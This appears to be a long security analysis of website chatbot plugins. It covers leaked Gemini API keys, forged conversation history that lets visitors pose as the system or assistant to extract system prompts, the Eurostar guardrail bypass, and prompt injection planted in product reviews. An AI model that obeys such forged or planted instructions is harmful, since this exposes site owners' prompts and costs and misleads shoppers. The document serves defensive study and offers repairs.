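The arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. Under CVSS 3.1, the version behind the two scores from 2026, a score adds a number for how easily someone can exploit the flaw to a number for the damage. For a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit easily, without an account or another person's help, the first number is about 3.89. When the damage stays within the vulnerable software, the second is

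6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)),

where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no harm, 0.22 for low harm and 0.56 for high harm, and the total rounds up to one decimal place. One low harm gives 3.89 + 1.41, or 5.3. One high harm gives 3.89 + 3.60, or 7.5. The gap between "medium" and "high" here is therefore one person's choice between two words.

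Wordfence rated the loss of confidentiality from CVE-2026-6639 as high, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-6639* (2026). NVD had not added its own score when it last changed its entry, on 12 August. The AIWU flaw exposed more than the others, including prompts and settings, but the key was surely the most valuable item, so it is hard to see why losing it should count as high in this plugin and low in another.

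The high rating is easier to defend. The CVSS standard lists the theft of an administrator's password as an example of high loss, even when the attacker gets little else, and Google tells customers to treat a Gemini key like a password. CVSS also has a setting for damage outside the vulnerable software, which could arguably apply when a flaw in a website plugin gives an attacker access to an account at a model provider. Using that setting would raise the AIWU score from 7.5 to 8.6. The scorers of the two flaws from 2026 did not use it.

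CVE-2026-1336 has a score of 5.3, which doesn't match its description. According to the description, outsiders can view the key, but the scoring details list only a low loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality. Counting the viewing as a low loss of confidentiality would raise the score to 6.5, and counting it as a high loss would raise it to 8.2. Deleting the key would also stop the chatbot, which might count as a loss of availability. The title mentions only "API Key Modification", so perhaps whoever scored the flaw considered only that part. INCIBE's copy has the same description and score, and a site owner who sorts updates by score would put this one well down the list.

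Even consistent scores would leave out the owner's bill. An older version of CVSS had an optional adjustment that could cover lost revenue, but version 3 dropped it. There is a reasonable case for leaving money out, because the same flaw might cost one owner the last ten dollars of a prepaid balance and another owner thousands, and the person who scores the plugin can't know which. But an owner can't estimate the likely bill from a score of 5.3. The account's spending limit is a better guide to how urgently to act.

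### How Google's public keys became secrets

A website can leak a key that gives access to a language model even if its chatbot plugin handles keys perfectly. For more than ten years, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets. Developers who followed its Maps instructions pasted the key into the web page, where any visitor could see it. This was reasonable at the time because Google used a Maps key to identify which project to bill, and owners could restrict where the key worked, though a determined person could get around those restrictions.

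Gemini used the same kind of key for a different purpose. Leon, who works at Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, describes how this can cause a leak. A developer publishes a Maps key as instructed, and somebody later switches on Gemini in the same Google project, perhaps for an internal experiment. If the key has no restrictions, it now works for Gemini too, and Google sends no warning. New keys were also unrestricted by default, so an owner who wanted only a map could unknowingly create a key that worked for every service enabled in the project.

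Leon's example is an experiment, but installing a chatbot could have the same effect. Suppose the bottle shop has had a map on its contact page since 2021 and installs a Gemini chatbot in 2025, using the same Google project. The plugin stores its new key safely on the server, but someone could now use the map key, which the owner has probably forgotten, to run Gemini at the shop's expense. Neither the map nor the chatbot plugin contains a mistake that a plugin database could list.

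Truffle Security found 2,863 live keys of this kind in a public archive of web pages from November 2025. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The archive covers only part of the web, so the true number was probably higher. The count includes every key found that could reach Gemini, whether or not anyone had abused it.

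Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Google's reply had some merit, because owners could restrict their keys and the settings page warned about unauthorised use of unrestricted ones. But the warning for a map key didn't cover a language model that arrived years later. Owners who had followed Google's instructions had no reason to check their keys again.

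Google changed its mind after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites on 1 December. The next day it reclassified the report from a "customer issue" to a bug, raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and had promised to fix the underlying cause. In January it classified the flaw as privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers they should not have. Google had still not finished fixing the underlying cause when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026.

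### Has Google finished the repair?

Google fixed the problem in stages. On 7 May 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* reports that since 28 May, Google AI Studio, Google's website for developers, has issued a new kind of key called an authorization key, or "auth key". An auth key belongs to a specific service identity and by default works only for Gemini. Google also promises to disable auth keys quickly if it detects a leak.

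The most important change came on 19 June, when Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys, as Google announced. A forgotten map key without restrictions no longer gives access to Gemini when someone enables Gemini in the same project. Chatbots that used an unrestricted key also stopped working until their owners restricted the key or created a new one.

Google also planned to reject all standard keys, even restricted ones, in September 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reported the plan as part of the solution. At the start of September, Google's documentation still had a notice telling customers to switch to auth keys by that month. But on 26 September TechDevNotes, a website that tracks changes to developer documentation, recorded that Google had removed the notice. Abbi Labs' guide to the rules, last updated on 29 November, mentions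 only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

So Google most likely did not finish the move on schedule, and there is no sign that it had finished by the end of November. It doesn't seem to have explained why. It may have held back because a complete cutoff would have disabled every chatbot whose owner had not replaced the key, including many that nobody maintains, but this is a guess.

The June change closed the route that Truffle Security found, which makes the delay less important. A standard key is still at risk if somebody has deliberately allowed it to use Gemini and also published it. Abbi Labs, which sells scans for leaked keys, describes how this can happen when people build apps with AI coding tools. The tool finds a public Firebase key in the code, reuses it for Gemini and adds Gemini to the services the key may use. An exposed auth key could also be stolen, though Google might disable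 it sooner.

### What stolen keys have cost

The largest publicly reported charges come from people who say they received the bills. Truffle Security collected three such reports after its disclosure. A developer wrote on Reddit that a stolen Gemini key had led to $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. The owner of a small Canadian business emailed Truffle Security about a $10,000 bill, and a developer in the company's online community described one for $1 million. Truffle Security presents these charges as consequences of the flaw it found, but a thief could have obtained any of the keys another way, such as from published source code. Some of these people may also have paid less than they were charged.

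"LLMjacking" is the security industry's name for using someone else's language model account without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident response business Mandiant, puts some victims' fraudulent bills at hundreds of thousands of dollars and describes underground markets for access to language models. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reported daily charges of more than $100,000. These markets help explain why a small shop's key is worth stealing, since the thief can sell the access to people who have never heard of the shop.

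Still, these are poor guides to what a typical chatbot owner would lose. Attackers who break into a company's cloud account may gain access to many services and high spending limits, whereas a small shop's chatbot key may have a low quota. People who are billed $40 also have little reason to write about it on Reddit. There seem to be no public figures for the average loss from a key leaked by a chatbot plugin, and none of the four CVE records above includes a report of anyone using a stolen key.

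The owner's best protection is a limit that stops spending. Google recommends billing alerts, which are useful but only warn the owner. At the rate in the Reddit report, about $1,700 an hour, an owner who slept through an alert for eight hours would owe nearly $14,000. A prepaid balance without automatic top-ups limits the loss to the money already in the account. A thief can still use up the balance and stop the chatbot from working, but for most small websites that would cost much less than an unlimited bill.

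## Why can a visitor falsify the conversation on some sites?

On some sites, a visitor can falsify the conversation because the chatbot plugin keeps the history in the visitor's browser and accepts it back unchecked. By changing the history before the model reads it, the visitor can get around the site's system prompt without the site owner's API key. Someone who has stolen the key can ignore the system prompt altogether.

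### A record in the visitor's hands

On some sites, the server keeps no copy of the conversation, so the visitor's browser sends the earlier messages, including the chatbot's answers, with each new question. The server adds the system prompt and any retrieved passages, then sends everything to the model. Visitors control what their browsers send, and the server has no record to check the messages against. A visitor can therefore rewrite one of the chatbot's answers, or add one it never gave, and the model receives the false answer labelled as its own.

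Kaya and colleagues found this flaw in eight plugins, which were on about 8,000 websites in August 2024. All eight accepted false assistant messages. Seven also accepted false system messages, which reach the model as further instructions from the site owner. The model still receives the owner's real system prompt, but cannot distinguish it from the false system messages because they carry the same label.

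The mistake is easy to make because the browser already displays the conversation, and a server that stores nothing is cheaper to run. Programmers of online shops learned long ago not to accept an item's price from the browser, because a customer could change it. The same rule applies to a conversation, but developers who have never thought about message roles don't see why anyone would forge old chat messages.

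Owners had little chance of noticing the false messages, because none of the eight plugins showed them in its dashboard. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it, and they left out all system messages. With three of the plugins, an owner could have found the false messages by checking the model provider's logs.

A visitor who falsifies a conversation changes only that conversation, which other visitors don't see. This harms the site's owner, who may pay for chatbot work unrelated to the site or have a private system prompt exposed. If the chatbot has tools, the visitor may be able to misuse those too.

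### What 300 live chatbots gave away

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular hosted service in their study. They tried to obtain each chatbot's system prompt, which providers train their models to withhold. A plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots. A false system message raised the rate to 56%, and a false assistant message to 55%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%) revealed their system prompts.

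These rates imply that both kinds of false message worked on only about 38% of the chatbots. Only the system message worked on roughly 18%, and only the assistant message on 17%. Chance may partly explain why just one kind worked on some chatbots, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Still, blocking only false system messages would have left more than half of the chatbots open to false assistant messages.

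The jump from 1% to 56% probably overstates the false label's effect, because the false messages also contained text written to persuade the model, while the plain request only asked for the system prompt. A fairer test would put the same persuasive text in an ordinary visitor's message, which the researchers did only in their laboratory.

The researchers also had no copies of the real system prompts to check against, so they read the replies and counted a success when at least three sentences looked like instructions to a chatbot. A model could invent such sentences, but this can't have happened often, since about three-quarters of the collected prompts closely matched known templates. The true exposure may have been greater than 73%, because the researchers used one simple deception and the most common failure was a refusal, which a persistent attacker might have overcome with different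 wording.

The researchers tested real organisations' chatbots without asking the owners first. Each request carried the researchers' contact details and came from an internet address that led to a page describing the research and how to opt out. They worked only in temporary sessions, left nothing behind except entries in the chat logs, and kept the collected data within the team. They also reported the flaw to the vendor through its bug bounty programme. That programme did not cover the 300 owners, who could opt out only if they noticed the requests. However, the intrusion was small, and a test on the researchers' own website could not have shown how other people set up their chatbots.

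By December 2024 the vendor had moved the history to its own servers, which fixed the flaw for all its customers. The other seven plugins were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025, and Kaya and colleagues reported no full fix for any of them.

### The same text under different labels

For the controlled experiment, the researchers built an imitation of a chatbot plugin on their own computers. They filled its index with 35 product pages from Nalgene, which sells reusable water bottles, and told the chatbot it was a Nalgene sales agent. Then they varied three things.

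- **The model.** They used 11 models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini), three Claude models from Anthropic and three Gemini models from Google.
- **The system prompt.** An "insecure" prompt gave the chatbot its job but set no firm limits on unrelated tasks. A "hardened" prompt told it to stay within its role and not to reveal its data. A "hardened-specific" prompt also prohibited programming. The researchers modelled all three on prompts from live sites.
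- **The message role.** The hostile text arrived in a system, assistant or user message. The user message stood for a plugin without the flaw, where visitors can speak only as themselves.

The researchers ran each combination ten times. They tested three aims: extracting the system prompt, making the chatbot write a program, and misusing a tool. For each aim, they drafted five wordings and kept the one that worked best on some of the models. They used ordinary attacks rather than trying to invent stronger ones because they wanted to measure how much the plugin's behaviour helped an attacker.

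Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, set apart from the conversation. A plugin that tries to add another usually gets an error from the provider, so the researchers could test false system messages only on OpenAI's models. This left 81 combinations and 810 runs for the extraction tests. This table gives the share of runs in which the chatbot revealed its system prompt.

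| Models | Role of the hostile message | Insecure prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened-specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | system | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| OpenAI (5) | assistant | 34% | 26% | 32% |
| OpenAI (5) | user | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (3) | assistant | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic (3) | user | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google (3) | assistant | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| Google (3) | user | 83% | 0% | 3% |

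Only the OpenAI rows allow a comparison of all three roles. Across the three prompts, extraction succeeded in 58% of those runs with a system message, 31% with an assistant message and 4% with a user message. Averaging over all 11 models would put the assistant role at about 40%, but the Gemini models raise that average and have no system-role results, so comparing it with the 58% would understate the gap between the two roles.

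The hardened prompts worked well when visitors could send only user messages, cutting the success rate from 12% to zero on OpenAI's models and from 83% to almost zero on Google's. They had no effect against false system messages. Against false assistant messages, they helped on Anthropic's models, made little difference on OpenAI's and coincided with a higher success rate on Google's. An owner who carefully wrote a strict system prompt could therefore lose most of its benefit through a flaw in the plugin's code. The results differed for the other two aims, where hardening made unrelated programming less likely but did not prevent tool misuse.

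The results also differed widely between models, and none was close to the 58% average for false system messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 revealed the system prompt in all 30 runs with a false system message, and GPT-4o mini did so in 27. GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini never did. However, GPT-4.1 mini revealed the prompt in ten of 30 runs with an assistant message, and in six of ten runs with an ordinary user message under the insecure prompt.

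Kaya and colleagues report that the flaw gives attackers a three- to eightfold advantage. For extraction, a single factor is hard to defend because user messages succeeded in only six of 150 runs on OpenAI's models, all six on the same model. A few different replies would change the ratio greatly.

All ten runs had the same result in 65 of the 81 combinations, so the repetitions add limited certainty and the experiment comes close to one trial of one wording on each model. A model that scored zero may have resisted false messages in general or only this wording. False roles also helped in smaller tests of two other styles of attack, by up to about three times.

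On the live sites, system and assistant messages worked about equally well, while on OpenAI's models in the laboratory, system messages worked nearly twice as often as assistant messages. The researchers used the same false message in both places, but they don't know which models the live chatbots ran. They asked the chatbots for their knowledge cutoff dates, but the answers were unreliable. A different mix of models could easily explain the difference.

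All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are not estimates for current models. But some sites may still be running old models, because an owner who set up a chatbot and forgot about it would have no reason to switch to a newer one.

### What a false label does to the model

Kaya and colleagues attribute these results to the gap in instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to resist hostile text in a visitor's message but not hostile text under a more trusted label. They compare this to other security systems whose makers tested them only under expected conditions.

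This is a good explanation for false assistant messages. OpenAI gives assistant messages no authority by default, so in principle a forged one should have achieved no more than a user message, but it succeeded nearly eight times as often on OpenAI's models. The assistant label normally marks only the model's own replies, so in an ordinary conversation the model should treat them as genuine and continue from them.

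False system messages may not need the same explanation. Under the hierarchy, the model should follow the site owner, and the system label identifies the message as the owner's. If an owner asked to see the system prompt, it would be reasonable to show it. GPT-4.1 may therefore have behaved as its training intended, because the plugin presented a visitor's message as the owner's. Training the model to follow the hierarchy more closely would not help with this, and might make it more likely to obey forged system messages.

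Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a text than by its role label. If so, a plugin that labels every message correctly still can't rely on the model to follow the labels. Correct labels are still worth having, because in the bottle shop experiment much the same text succeeded in 58% of runs under one label and 4% under another.

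### How to repair the flaw

The simplest fix is to keep the conversation history on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and an identifier for the conversation. The server labels the new message as the user's, adds it to the history and sends the whole history to the model. Visitors can still type anything, but they can't label it as a message from the chatbot or the system.

After this repair, the server stores people's conversations, so it has to protect them and eventually delete them. It also has to check that each identifier belongs to the visitor who sends it. Otherwise, one visitor might open or continue another's chat.

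A plugin can also let the model provider store the conversation. Kaya and colleagues suggested Threads, an OpenAI feature that kept conversations on OpenAI's servers. However, OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, which included Threads, on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. A newer feature, Conversations, replaces Threads, but OpenAI offers no automated tool for moving old threads across. Chatbots that relied on Threads now fail unless their plugin's developers have rewritten that part of the code.

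The other repair leaves the history in the browser but lets the server detect changes. Before sending a message to the browser, the server uses a secret key to calculate a signature, a short code that depends on the message's exact content. When the message comes back, the server recalculates the signature and checks that it matches the original. Changing even one character changes the signature, and the visitor cannot calculate the new one without the key, which never leaves the server.

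The signature has to cover the message's role as well as its text, or a visitor can relabel a genuine user message as a system message. It should also cover the conversation and the message's place in it, because otherwise a visitor could move genuine messages between chats, reorder them or drop some. Keeping the history on the server avoids these problems, so it is probably the safer choice for a small plugin.

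*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared integrity checks of this general kind with filters that look for suspicious text. The integrity checks detected all 126 alterations to stored history with each model and raised no false alarms, while the older text filters flagged 35 to 50% of harmless conversations. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the check only compares two codes and doesn't have to judge what a message means. Still, the comparison shows why a plugin author should not rely on searching the history for hostile phrases. The paper also cites earlier work in which checking stored history made a system only 2 to 4% slower.

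None of these repairs stops direct prompt injection in an ordinary user message. A signature proves only that the chatbot gave a certain answer, so if a visitor talks the chatbot into saying something foolish, the server will sign that too. In the tests by Giovanny and colleagues, hostile instructions that lacked the usual telltale features succeeded nearly half the time despite the protective layers, about as often as with no protection. Repairing the history stops visitors from impersonating the owner or the chatbot, but resisting direct injection still depends on the model and the system prompt.

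### Eurostar's unchecked signatures

Signatures don't protect messages that the server doesn't check. The train operator Eurostar had this problem with the customer service chatbot on its website. The chatbot was Eurostar's own, not one of the plugins in the study, but it had a similar flaw.

In 2025, Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security company, found that visitors could falsify earlier messages in their conversations with Eurostar's chatbot. The browser sent the whole conversation back to the server each time. A filter, called a guardrail, checked messages for forbidden content and signed the ones it approved, but the server verified only the signature on the latest message. Earlier messages could therefore contain text that the guardrail had never approved, and the model received them as part of the conversation. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*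 (Willing, 2025) gives the fullest account and quotes Donald's blog post at length.

Donald used this to get past the guardrail and obtain the system prompt and the name of the model. He also reported three related weaknesses. The model revealed internal information when manipulated. The chat window treated the model's output as web page code without making it safe, so Donald could run code in his own browser. The server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

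Pen Test Partners sent its report on 11 June 2025 to the address Eurostar had published for such reports, and followed up a week later, but got no answer to either message, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. After nearly a month, the firm used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who told it to submit the report through the programme it had already tried. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and could find no record of the report.

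According to Pen Test Partners' account in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), a Eurostar security executive suggested during these exchanges that the researchers' persistence could look like blackmail. Donald replied in the blog post that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the original email.

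Whether Eurostar fixed all the flaws is unclear. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing in December, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". The firm may have confirmed only what it could see from outside, without learning what Eurostar had changed on its servers.

### Was customer data at risk, and were these vulnerabilities?

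Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", because a customer login protects all data. Donald, of Pen Test Partners, also wrote that the prompt injection had not exposed other users' data. The firm's warnings were mostly about what could happen if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings or accounts.

But the evidence for "no risk" is weaker than it sounds, because Donald did not test whether one visitor could open another's conversation, which would have meant intruding on a real customer. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) reported that Donald was unable to access other customers' data, but City AM quotes the firm as saying that "no attempt was made" to do so.

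Eurostar's statement is convincing about customer accounts, since a chatbot that answers general questions does not need access to them. The statement is less informative about the chats. Passengers asking for help may type in names, travel plans or booking numbers, and a login on the account system would not protect those details in a public chat window. Whether anyone could have read the chats depends on how Eurostar stored them, which it has not explained publicly. Eurostar also said it had dealt promptly with issues found in early testing, which is hard to reconcile with a report that went unanswered for weeks.

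Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models, argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities at all. By D'Angelo's definition, a vulnerability crosses a security boundary, such as the separation between two users, and has a demonstrated effect, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action. D'Angelo then went through the four findings:

- Getting past the guardrail only let Donald steer the model with different text, which matters little when the chatbot has no tools or special access.
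- The system prompt was not much of a secret. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, and xAI publishes those for its chatbot, Grok.
- The unsafe display of web code was a real bug, but Donald showed only "self-XSS", in which the code runs in the browser of the person who caused it. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, excludes such findings unless they affect other accounts.
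- The unchecked identifiers might have let one customer reach another's chat, but nobody had shown that they did.

Much of this is right, and the disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. Donald conceded in the post that the issues "weren't desperately serious", and D'Angelo agreed with the recommended repairs, which were to check messages and identifiers on the server and to avoid displaying the model's output as raw code. City AM wrote in its headline that the chatbot left customers "exposed", which is more than Donald demonstrated.

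D'Angelo's definition is too narrow, though, because it mixes up whether a flaw exists with how much damage it has done. Eurostar had decided that every message must pass a filter, but its server didn't enforce this. That is a specific, fixable mistake in the code, whatever the model did next. The vulnerability databases likewise list many flaws without evidence that anyone has used them. The definition also leaves out cost. Someone who gets past a public chatbot's guardrail may be able to use the model for other work at the company's expense, even without touching customer data.

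D'Angelo's argument applies better to Eurostar than to a plugin. Eurostar knew what its chatbot could reach and could judge the danger. A plugin's developer cannot, because thousands of site owners install the same code and some connect it to order systems or customer records. An unchecked history that is nearly harmless on a site with a simple help chatbot could be serious on one of those connected sites.

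## How does text on a website become an instruction to its chatbot?

A visitor who falsifies a conversation affects only their own chat, but one who posts a review can affect other people's chats, because the chatbot may read the review whenever a shopper asks about the product. This can happen on any website that publishes what strangers write and has a plugin that collects it, even if the plugin keeps the conversation history safe.

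### How a review reaches the model

Suppose the page for one of the shop's bottles has the owner's description, followed by customer reviews. People can easily tell the two apart by the layout, the star ratings and the reviewers' names. The page's code separates them too, usually by putting the reviews in their own container.

The plugin's crawler removes that separation when it strips out the code and saves the visible words. Many crawlers revisit the site on a schedule, so a new review can enter the chatbot's stored text without anyone at the shop doing anything.

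Software then cuts the text into passages. Kaya and colleagues based their experimental settings on OpenAI's search tool, using passages of 600 tokens, or roughly 450 English words, with each passage overlapping the next by half. A passage that long can easily contain the end of the owner's description and the first few reviews.

A separate model calculates an embedding for each passage, a long list of numbers that represents what the text is about. When a shopper asks a question, the plugin calculates an embedding for the question too and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. This comparison doesn't account for who wrote a passage, so a review that names the bottle several times may match the question better than the owner's description.

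The plugin then adds the chosen passages to the model's input. The model might infer from the style that a customer wrote a sentence about two years of daily use, but nothing in the input labels it as a customer's.

An instruction planted in a review keeps working because the plugin stores a copy, so its author doesn't have to be online when a shopper asks about the product. Deleting the review may not help immediately, since the copy can stay in the index until the plugin next crawls the site. Plugins that read the page a visitor has open don't have this delay, but they also pass a hostile review to the chatbot as soon as it appears.

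### What the plugins did with strangers' text

Fifteen of the 17 plugins collected third-party content (text that the site's owner did not write) from the test pages that Kaya and colleagues prepared. The instruction hierarchy assigns such text to the tool role, which has the least authority, but only one plugin put it there.

| Role given to retrieved text | Plugins | Sites with these plugins, April 2025 |
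|---|---|---|
| system | 7 | about 12,900 |
| assistant | 4 | about 2,800 |
| user | 3 | about 1,100 |
| tool | 1 | about 560 |

The seven plugins that used the system role were on about three-quarters of all the sites in the study, though not every owner will have switched on the crawler. The researchers read the role in OpenAI's logs for three of the seven. For the other four, they had to ask the chatbot itself about five products and take the majority answer, so those results are less certain.

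Kaya and colleagues suggest that some developers may have put retrieved text in the system prompt to make sure the model used it. That would be understandable, because a developer who tests the chatbot with product questions sees good answers, and the danger becomes visible only when somebody plants a hostile passage. The plugin that used the tool role relied on OpenAI's own retrieval feature, so its developer may have got the right label without having to think about it.

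Owners would have had trouble tracing a strange answer to its source. Only two of the 15 plugins showed the retrieved text in their logs, while the other 13 recorded just the visitor's questions and the chatbot's replies. For five of those 13, the owner could have found the text in the model provider's logs, but for the other eight, the owner had no way to see it.

### A check of 100 shops

The researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with working chatbots to find out whether the chatbots were reading customers' reviews. Of these, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 shops' chatbots about particular reviews, and 13 gave specific details from them.

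These 13 shops were exposed because text from strangers was reaching the model. The check does not show that anyone had attacked them, or that an attack would have worked. The researchers chose not to plant anything on real websites, so they could not learn whether these chatbots would obey an instruction in a review. Some shops may also read reviews before publishing them, which would give them a chance to catch a hostile one.

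The paper's summary applies the 13% figure to e-commerce websites in general, but all 100 shops used the same hosted chat service, the most popular in the study. Other plugins may collect more or less. Even for that service, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%, because the sample was small.

The check probably missed some exposed shops. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and several chatbots declined to discuss customers at all, though they may still have had reviews in their index. Strangers' text can also reach a chatbot through guest posts, support threads, community pages and social media feeds, which the researchers didn't check.

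### Five ways to insert the same comment

Kaya and colleagues tested whether models would obey such text on their imitation plugin, which held 35 pages of Nalgene bottles. They added a malicious comment to a product page, instructing the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a rival brand. The comment began with the product's name so that retrieval would find it. A simulated shopper then asked about the product. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the chatbot ran the search and gave the shopper links from the results.

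The researchers inserted the retrieved passage in five ways, either at the end of the system prompt or after the shopper's question as a separate system, assistant, user or tool message. They tried each with and without tags around the passage that marked it as data. The experiment used the same 11 models, three system prompts and ten repetitions as the one on false messages, for a total of 2,940 runs. Again, only OpenAI's models could be tested with a separate system message.

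The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs with the "insecure" system prompt.

| Where the passage went | All 11 models, no tags | All 11 models, tags | OpenAI's 5 models, no tags | OpenAI's 5 models, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appended to the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| separate system message | not tested | not tested | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
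| user message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without tags, the attack worked about three times as often when the passage was part of the system prompt as when it was a tool message. But these cases differ in position as well as label, because the passage comes before the shopper's question in the system prompt and after it in a tool message. In the tests with separate messages on OpenAI's models, only the label differed. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with the system role and 8% with the tool role, so the label itself has a large effect.

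The user role was also a poor choice because it makes the stranger's comment look like the shopper typed it, and a chatbot is supposed to do what shoppers ask within the shop's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the comment in all 120 of their runs with the user role.

A stricter system prompt helped only a little. With the "hardened" prompt and no tags, the attack's success rate fell from 41% to 35% when the text was appended to the system prompt, and from 13% to 6% when it was in a tool message. Some attacks succeeded even through tool messages, though most of those successes came from the same two Gemini models.

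Kaya and colleagues recommend tags for every plugin, but their results clearly support this only for OpenAI's models. Across all the arrangements, tags cut the attack success rate on those models from 22% to 11%. The rate stayed at about 8% on Anthropic's models and rose from 43% to 53% on Google's. Developers whose plugins let owners choose among providers can't assume that tags will protect every provider's models.

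### Why some of the better models did worse

When the passage was part of the system prompt, six of the 11 models never obeyed it under the insecure prompt without tags. Of the other five, GPT-4.1 obeyed in five of ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, and o4-mini and the two Gemini 2.5 models in all ten. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to larger, more advanced models being better at following additional instructions in a system prompt.

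A real system prompt may contain a dozen rules, including when to use each tool, and a good model applies all of them, even one near the end. When the plugin pastes a review into the same message, an instruction in that review looks like one more rule. A weaker model may be safer here simply because it overlooks the instruction.

Size does not fully explain the results, because o4-mini obeyed despite being small, and the full-size GPT-4o never did. The five models that obeyed were among the newest tested, so an owner who switched to a newer model to get better answers could have made the chatbot easier to hijack. Later models may have been trained to resist this better, but the plugin would still present a stranger's words as the owner's.

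### Would the attack work on a real site?

The experiment required a web search tool, which few chatbots had. In April 2025, Kaya and colleagues found that 43 chatbots on the most popular hosted service had the search tool they tested. A chatbot without such a tool could still repeat false or hostile text, but the experiment did not measure how often.

It also relied mainly on one comment, so a different wording might do better or worse. In smaller tests, a plain instruction sometimes worked about four times as well as the main wording. The well-known style that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions worked least well, probably because providers train models to resist it.

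A planted comment also has to be retrieved before it can reach the model. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of adding text to a product listing so that a shopping assistant would recommend it. Earlier studies had given the altered listing straight to the model, but Yin and colleagues put it back in the index, where it had to compete with other listings. When they altered listings that had ranked tenth, about a fifth were no longer retrieved. The crudest attack, a fixed command to the model, failed at this step about 40% of the time because the extra text made the listing a worse match for the question. Listings with text that another AI model had written and refined were usually still retrieved.

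Retrieval is probably a weaker barrier on a small shop's website. Yin and colleagues used queries with at least 40 competing products, but a shopper at the bottle shop may ask about one bottle by name. Few passages will mention that bottle, and a review on its product page is likely to be one of them.

### What people have planted on the web

Public web pages do contain hostile instructions. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari and three colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Kaya and colleagues used to count chatbots. Khodayari's team looked for thousands of known phrases, checked the matches by hand and confirmed 12,075 instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages.

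Website operators had planted about 81% of these instructions on their own sites, often to keep AI companies from copying their content or to disrupt crawlers. Another 18% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job postings. Comments and other user posts, the route that matters most for a shop's chatbot, contained 220 of the instructions, or 1.8%, on 127 pages.

These figures are minimums. The search could miss unfamiliar wordings, languages other than English, and subtle instructions, such as a competitor's carefully worded product review that contains none of the search phrases. The archive also leaves out much of social media. Nearly all the instructions the search found were blunt commands to abandon the current task, the style that did worst in the tests by Kaya and colleagues.

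Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the instructions and asked for summaries. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when given plain text and 1.1% of the time when given a structured snapshot of the page. This is a concern because most chatbot crawlers discard the structure, which can show that text is hidden or out of place. Small models did worst, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. The test did not include live chatbots, and summarizing a page is a different task from answering a customer.

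Google searched the same archive and found similar results, with many pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions for AI systems to stay away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the harmful ones looked like amateur experiments. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases.

Security companies have reported more deliberate attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42, whose parent company Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, acknowledged that it knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text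 meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of a planted review or comment hijacking a chatbot embedded in a website. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the shopper would see just a slightly odd recommendation, most site owners could not see the passage that caused it, and vulnerability databases don't track such incidents. Still, the small number of instructions found in users' comments suggests that attackers were not widely trying this in late 2025.

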